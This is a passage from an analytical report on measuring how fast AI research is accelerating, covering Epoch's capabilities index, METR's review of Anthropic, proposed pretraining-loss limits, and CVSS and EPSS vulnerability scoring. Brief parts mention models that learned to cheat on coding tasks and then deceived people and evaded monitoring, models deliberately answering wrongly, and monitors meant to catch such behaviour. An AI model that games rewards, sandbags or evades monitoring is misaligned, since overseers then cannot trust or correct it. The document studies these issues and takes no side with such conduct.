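The acceleration route also covers the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic neglected this possibility in its February Risk Report, and METR criticised the omission in its May review. A rule triggered only when models replaced the whole research staff would miss it too.

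### How benchmarks become a slope

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because it saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If some models take both an old benchmark and a harder new one, their results link the two, and the scale can continue after the old one saturates.

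Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The slope is how many points the best score gains per year. Points don't measure harm, but an analyst can still compare slopes from different periods. That comparison assumes that a 10-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Whether that holds depends on how the statistical model treats difficulty.

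Another measure, METR's time horizon, gives some support to the finding of faster progress in 2024. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI notes that this measure accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It linked the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning and predicted a slower pace once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computation. If that is right, some accelerations will end on their own.

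### What two scores can prove

Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, at 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, at 174. That is a gain of 5 points in 67 days, or about 27 points a year. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the rate of progress seems to have almost doubled.

The scores are uncertain, however. If each has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. Dividing by 67/365 of a year gives the rate a standard error of about 15 points a year. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to 57 points a year, which includes both the old trend and a quadrupling of it. Even if the trend hadn't changed, measurement error would produce a gain of at least 5 points about one time in five.

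Epoch AI's published intervals for leading models from late 2025 suggest that a standard error of 2 points is reasonable but towards the high end. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (interval 149.0 to 157.0) and GPT-5.1 scored 150.3 (interval 148.8 to 152.0). If these are 95 percent intervals, the standard errors are about 2.0 and 0.8. With a standard error of 1 point per score, the rate would have a standard error of about 8 points a year, and a gain of 5 points or more would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time.

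That would be more suggestive, but still weak evidence, because people tend to calculate a rate after a striking release. With many releases a year, a few will look like accelerations by chance.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did much better than its predecessors. Observers disagreed about whether the improvement was a single jump or the start of a steeper trend.

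The difference matters because the effect of a jump on the slope soon fades. Suppose scores rise by 14 points a year, apart from one jump of 5 points. If the measurement period includes the jump, the measured rate is 44 points a year over two months, 19 over a year, and 16.5 over two years. If the rate had doubled instead, the slope would stay at 28 while the doubling lasted.

One explanation for a jump was that the Mythos models are larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, and a larger model can do better without any change in the pace of research. Critics also suspected that Anthropic had optimised more for the benchmarks in its own version of the index.

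Anthropic said that its technical staff had become about four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that AI helped as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It considered this very unlikely, but said that believing it would radically shorten its forecasts.

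Later models weakened the case that progress had only made a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone fit such a jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Adding more of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

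Both explanations may be partly right. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. It also excludes Mythos models, fits other trends and notes that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise. A jump followed by moderate acceleration would call for different forecasts from a clean doubling, even though the two look similar over a few months.

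### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to settle the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined scores for unreleased models and data on computation, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves. The staff involved were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

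Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets out the benchmark evidence, which comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Analysis | New rate divided by old rate |
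|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 percent interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95 percent interval covers only errors in the models' scores, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to treat task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone can't rule out a small acceleration.

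The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with a doubling. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Whether the threshold is met could depend on the choice of models, because Anthropic's policy refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose.

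METR's conclusion also rested on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic's redactions included its forecasts for future models and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. A plausible reason for the redactions is that Anthropic didn't want to speed up competitors, but this leads to the greatest secrecy about an acceleration when the evidence for it would be most useful.

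A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how much can depend on a small difference. Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July, although METR considered it plausible that it had.

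### False alarms and late detection

More data makes a slope more reliable but delays the alarm. With models released at times *t*, the standard error of a fitted slope is

*s* / √(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²),

where *s* is the error in each score and *t̄* is the average release time. Suppose a developer releases one model at the start and one each month after that, and each score has an error of 2 points. Normal progress is 14 points a year, and the developer wants to detect a doubling to 28. It might set off the alarm at a measured rate of 21, halfway between the two, or wait for 28.

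| Months of data | Error in the rate | False alarms, cut-off 21 | Missed doublings, cut-off 21 | False alarms, cut-off 28 | Missed doublings, cut-off 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 26% | 26% | 10% | 50% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6% | 6% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 9 | 2.6 | 0.4% | 0.4% | Below 0.1% | 50% |

If the developer checked a fresh three-month period every quarter with a cut-off of 21, it would get about one false alarm a year. Nine months of data would nearly eliminate false alarms, but by then a real doubling in speed would have produced 21 points of progress, as much as a year and a half at the normal rate. In practice, alarms would probably be slower still, because models differ in size and purpose, so their scores scatter around the trend even when they are accurate.

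Collecting more data doesn't improve the last column, because if the true rate is exactly twice the old one, the measured rate falls below the cut-off half the time. To catch a doubling reliably, a developer has to respond to a measured rate somewhat below twice the old one, and both of Anthropic's disputed figures are in that range.

The right cut-off for an alarm depends on the response it triggers. Extra monitoring does little harm if the alarm is false, so a developer could begin it after three months of progress at 1.5 times the old rate. The developer might want six months of data before delaying a training run.

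The measurements may also get worse as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If models saturate the hardest tests before new ones are ready, measured progress can slow while real progress continues to accelerate.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

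METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but much less sure what did. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026.

Scores and dates are enough to measure a speed-up, but attributing it to AI also requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic can't easily run a second research department without AI for comparison, and its staff disagree about the cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

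One indirect approach is to calculate how much help AI would have to give. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling in the pace of progress, with effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. If computation still grows only threefold, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27. They normally supply a factor of 3, and 27 is 3³, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

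Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experiments). Tripling that pace without more computation for experiments would require researchers' labour to become nine times as productive. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty. She then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research is faster.

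That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported on average in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and other measures point to smaller gains:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.
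- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this much code implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed.
- In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Under Cotra's model, if researchers at Anthropic were only twice as productive, AI would account for much less than a doubling. But the survey covered March 2026, before Anthropic's latest models, and METR suspects that people report productivity gains inaccurately. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it objected to the small sample and broad questions in an internal survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

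Attribution affects Anthropic's threshold in two ways. The explicit condition is easy to meet, since automation only has to be a plausible and substantial cause. But the baseline also depends on attribution, because it includes the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. Suppose the rate has risen from 14 to 28 points a year and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, or about 11 points. Without AI, the rate would have been about 17. The actual rate is 1.65 times that, which falls short of a doubling even if METR's two central estimates are correct.

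Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from the public report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That could still be right if the acceleration exceeds 2, if AI's share exceeds 80 percent, or if Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects soon.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic took that last route. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

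A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can apply to a trend even if no single model reaches it. The resulting designation is unusual because it does not belong to any model, and a reader of the system card would not learn that it existed.

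Using a forecast reduces the delay of waiting for benchmark results, which reflect research already finished, but it also makes the designation harder to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The consequences are mostly plans for more oversight. Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, regular checks of its models' goals, and internal jailbreak testing that outperforms its bug bounty participants. It must report publicly on all of this, with outside review.

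Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to slow down. Under its policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and the delay would last until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic seems to recognise this gap. In a roadmap published on 19 October, it said that policies on dangerous models might also need to address the pace of development itself, and it planned to produce a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

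## Pretraining loss as a continuous scale for shared limits

Twelve days after Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for developers to pace their work together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that they should compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Loss is continuous, so it can track progress without dividing it into levels. But Pachocki also wanted shared limits on loss, which would still require a decision about where to set them.

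### How loss and perplexity work

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*, then for *N* tokens

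loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Lower values are better. For a text of two tokens:

- A model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a loss of (0.693 + 2.079) / 2 = 1.386 and a perplexity of *e*^1.386 = 4.
- A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2.

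A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. Pachocki argues that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a better compressor, so progress in compression is what to track.

### The proposal and OpenAI's curve

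Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki had already argued in September that no developer had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

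As a first step, he published OpenAI's own figures. He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's code held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

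According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came entirely from training after pretraining. This explains the flat part of the curve.

The steep part is harder to interpret. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw thinks that OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, much of the acceleration is temporary catching up. gw does not claim to have proved this but considers it the default explanation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspected that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

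Loss and capability tests also give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI's capabilities index accelerated in April 2024, while the loss of OpenAI's models was barely changing. When that loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index showed no matching change in trend. An alarm based on loss would therefore have gone off almost two years after one based on benchmarks. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

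### OpenAI's successive limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made limits of this kind a company position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

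Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

The proposal lacks most of what would make it an if-then commitment. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to those that did not. In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on an opening offer but fairly accurate for now, since the proposal does not yet require anyone to stop anything.

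Perplexity is also an odd measure for a limit "relative to people". Language models have long been better than people at predicting the next token, even when they were much worse than people at most jobs, so a developer can't tell from a model's perplexity how far it is above or below human ability.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, from Claude 1 to three unreleased models. 机器之心 reported that the newest, from November, had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on general capability. Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures for pacing. He wants them to help prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, from happening without human oversight.

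Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also measure loss during training, so they could stop before crossing a limit.

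Kaplan has three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists his examples, which set each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 |
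| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same as 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same as 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. A shared limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This is strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's view that loss tracks the quality of the base model. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answer without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 use, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

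Kaplan also objects that developers can manipulate the figure by changing how they arrange training or format the test. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, which is much easier than making them look better, the usual worry about benchmarks. Raschka mentions that developers experiment with how much code is in the training mix. If the test text were code, as OpenAI's is, a developer near the limit could leave some code out of pretraining and add it later.

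His remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get the reward by cheating. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, cites 2025 Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks then deceived people and evaded monitoring, even in situations they had not trained on.

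It is uncertain how much a limit would change developers' behaviour, since they already invest heavily in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI spent 18 months on one base model, which shows that a developer stuck at a fixed loss could keep making its models much more capable. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use their time at the limit to find better ways to train, and so be ready to advance quickly once the limit loosened.

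In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) criticised compute-based laws on similar grounds, because legislators were relying on pretraining just as companies were turning to reasoning. OpenAI's curve suggests pretraining has since become a major source of progress again, so a rule that covers only what happens after pretraining would have a similar gap.

Kaplan therefore proposes measuring general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. Anthropic would share such data with OpenAI and other developers. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

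The new list partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. The list covers the gains that loss misses, and one of its items, evading monitoring, bears directly on the question OpenAI wants its first limit to address. But METR found at Anthropic that it is hard to estimate how much AI is speeding up research. Loss is much easier to measure, and a developer would have less room to argue about whether it had crossed a limit.

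### Why a continuous scale still needs a line

Developers can tighten some safeguards with every small fall in loss, for example by monitoring a slightly larger share of each new model's work. But a training run either continues or stops. Under a loss limit of 0.80, a developer could use a model that reached 0.801 but would have to stop training before 0.799, even though nobody could tell the two models apart in use.

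The scale doesn't show where to set the limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. A loss of 0.80 measures only how well a model predicts a particular sample of text, whereas a capability threshold describes something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a weapon.

Developers could instead space the limits to leave enough time for work on monitoring, but the right spacing depends on the pace of progress. Suppose they set a limit at every 0.05 fall in loss. Getting from one limit to the next would take 0.05 / 0.022 = 2.3 years at OpenAI's rate from 2022 to early 2026, and 0.05 / 0.156 = 0.32 years, or less than four months, at the rate since then. If gw is right that the recent rate reflects catching up, limits spaced to suit that rate would soon be too far apart.

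The monitoring milestone also needs a precise pass mark, because a precise loss figure would not make up for a vague test. OpenAI might require that a monitor catch 95 percent of the answers a model deliberately gets wrong. The monitor that OpenAI tested on GPT-6 Astra would have fallen far short. Under such a rule, a developer would have to take the test when its model reached a set loss, and could continue only if it passed.

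### Why developers can't yet compare their values

To share a limit, developers also need a common unit for loss. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each developer measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

One difference is how models divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.80. If the other divides it into 200, its average is 1.00, and it looks worse despite being just as good. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would correct for it, giving both models a score of 0.20.

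The choice of text is harder to fix. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well without necessarily being better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. They couldn't compare models by loss on a fixed dataset because the training data differed, so they used benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If large developers' progress is similar, much of it comes from changes in training data, which also make their models' losses hard to compare.

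Developers can't publish a shared test text either, because models would soon train on it. An outside body could keep the text secret and run every developer's base model on it, but developers would have to give that body access to models they may not have announced. Until that happens, Mowshowitz thinks it is enough to follow each developer's own models over time. That would show whether one developer was speeding up, but it would not give several developers the same limit. If each agreed to stop after its loss fell another 0.05 on its own test, the developer with the most predictable text might have to make much more progress to reach that limit.

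Compute avoids this problem because developers can all count it in the same units. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the compute companies use to improve AI capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Such a limit could cover reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, but like the compute thresholds in law, it would miss gains from better algorithms.

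## What vulnerability scoring shows about fine-grained scales

Computer security teams have used fine-grained scores for much longer than AI developers have. They score vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can exploit) because new ones appear faster than anyone can fix them. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) counted more than 15,000 vulnerabilities added to the main US database in the first three months of 2026.

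Two public scoring systems help teams decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. One uses a formula to combine experts' ratings. The other forecasts attacks, so people can check its forecasts against the attacks that occur.

### How CVSS turns eight ratings into a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, a rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and most values have a numerical weight.

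One of FIRST's worked examples is a 2009 flaw in Adobe Acrobat. An attacker who got someone to open a malicious PDF could run code on that person's computer.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Acrobat flaw | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attack comes from | Local | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low | 0.77 |
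| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs first | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Whether someone else has to do something | Required | 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component's security authority | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How badly the attack harms each | High for all three | 0.56 each |

The first four weights give the exploitability, and the last three give the impact:

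- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835.
- Impact: 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.873.

The sum is 7.708, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8. A score of 0 is None, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical, so this flaw is High. The eight metrics allow 2,592 combinations of ratings. The formula reduces these to at most 101 scores, and the bands group those scores into five levels.

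### How often raters disagree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether different people choose the same ratings. The researchers surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant rated four flaws from short descriptions. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced raters said often caused arguments.

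About 60 percent of participants agreed with FIRST that the attack vector for the Acrobat flaw was Local. The other 40 percent chose Network, and some pointed out that the PDF would arrive over the network. For a similar flaw in Google Chrome, FIRST's answer is Network, but about 30 percent chose Local. One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses", and participants split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw the researchers examined.

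FIRST gives the Acrobat and Chrome flaws the same ratings on every metric except attack vector. The two disputed metrics therefore allow the same four scores for both:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 7.8, High | 8.6, High |
| Network | 8.8, High | 9.6, Critical |

FIRST's score for the Chrome flaw is 8.8. If participants chose values for the two metrics independently and agreed on the rest, 28 percent of them (0.7 × 0.4) would have rated it Critical.

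Nine months later, 59 participants re-rated two of the flaws they had rated originally, and 68 percent of participants put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed band. 27 went up and 24 went down, so participants had not simply become stricter.

Ratings in ordinary work are probably more consistent than this. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose disputed metrics, and two of the four flaws in the follow-up were weaknesses that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. Raters at work also tend to know the software better. But more years of CVSS experience did not make people more accurate. Consulting the official documentation while rating did help, though about 30 percent of participants had never read it.

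### Severity mistaken for risk

Even if every rater agreed, a CVSS score would not show how likely an attack was. Art Manion, who contributed to CVSS and worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), explained in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) that he had wanted information for better risk decisions but had found severity and impact "With numbers".

One criticism that SEI researchers made in 2018, according to Wunder and colleagues, is that companies often treat the basic CVSS severity score as a measure of risk. CVSS has optional metrics that adjust the score for current threats and for a company's own systems. Seventy percent of the survey's participants wanted to adapt the basic score, but only 55 percent used these metrics at work.

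The other criticism is that nobody had justified the formula "empirically or theoretically". It does look arbitrary. For example, it raises one term to the 15th power when scope changes. Mell, Spring and colleagues later compared the formula with the judgement of CVSS's own experts in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. The scores differed from the experts' consensus by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. So the formula summarises expert opinion about severity quite well, but this doesn't show that the experts know which flaws will cause harm.

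Version 4.0, released in 2023, addresses both criticisms. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures "Severity, not Risk". Labels now show which metrics a score includes. CVSS-B contains only the base metrics, while CVSS-BTE also covers threats and the user's environment. FIRST removed the scope metric and replaced the old formula. It grouped 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets and had experts compare the sets to rank them by severity.

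The new method has a clearer basis in expert judgement, but it is harder to follow, and users have been slow to switch. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) still describes version 3.1 as the most widely accepted. The SEI's own vulnerability team, CERT/CC, has published a set of decision tables for version 4.0 that give the named band without a number.

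### A probability that people can check

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, a machine learning model that uses 1,477 variables, such as the vendor, the flaw's age and whether anyone has published attack code. The model's developers had records of attacks on 12,243 vulnerabilities over six and a half years.

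If EPSS gives each of 1,000 vulnerabilities a 20 percent chance of being attacked in the following month, attackers should target about 200 of them. Jacobs and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for December 2022 and found that they matched closely. The average squared difference between them, known as the Brier score, was 0.016, where 0 is perfect. The score is low partly because attacks are rare. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 of about 192,000 vulnerabilities that month, so giving every vulnerability a 4 percent chance would have scored 0.04. EPSS's score was about 60 percent lower.

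Jacobs and colleagues also compared how much work each system would create:

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all vulnerabilities to fix | Share of attacked vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or higher | About 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS of comparable effort | About 15% | 90.4% |
| CVSS of 7.0 or higher | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS of 8.8 percent or higher | 7.3% | About 82% |

EPSS gave similar protection for about an eighth of the work. The developers found a similar saving with version 4 in 2025. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, improved on version 4 by 23 percent on the company's measure of ranking accuracy. The company runs the model and sells support for it, so outside tests are valuable.

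Martinuz and Ceravolo set a harder test. They took each vulnerability's EPSS and CVSS scores 30 days after publication, excluded vulnerabilities that the US government already listed as exploited, and used each system's scores to select 5 percent of the rest. They then checked which vulnerabilities the government added to its list within 180 days. Of the 40 added that were published from mid-March to December 2025, the EPSS selection included 16 and the CVSS selection included 5. For early 2026, the figures were 3 and 4 out of 11, too few to show which system did better. In both periods, more than half of the vulnerabilities added to the list were in neither selection.

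The same test showed that CVSS, despite its 101-step scale, does little to distinguish among the most severe flaws, where users had to choose. In the 2025 group, the researchers had 1,919 places to fill, but the scores alone settled only 241. The remaining candidates were tied at 9.8, so the researchers filled the other 1,678 places by publication date.

EPSS probabilities can also change as evidence arrives. One flaw published in December 2025 had a probability of 3.5 percent after a week and 64 percent after a month, and the government added it to its list in March. Its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 over the same three weeks because the researchers' rules gave priority to a rating from a different organisation.

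*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that the EPSS probability leaves out how much damage an attack would do. The probability also depends on what attackers usually do. Hellsten and colleagues, who modelled the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, explain that substation equipment gets very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from it. A state that wants to cause a blackout may attack it anyway.

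### Four questions in place of a score

In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stopped requiring federal agencies to use CVSS to decide what to fix first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Under CISA (2026), deadlines now depend on four questions:

- Can the public reach the system?
- Is the flaw on the government's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
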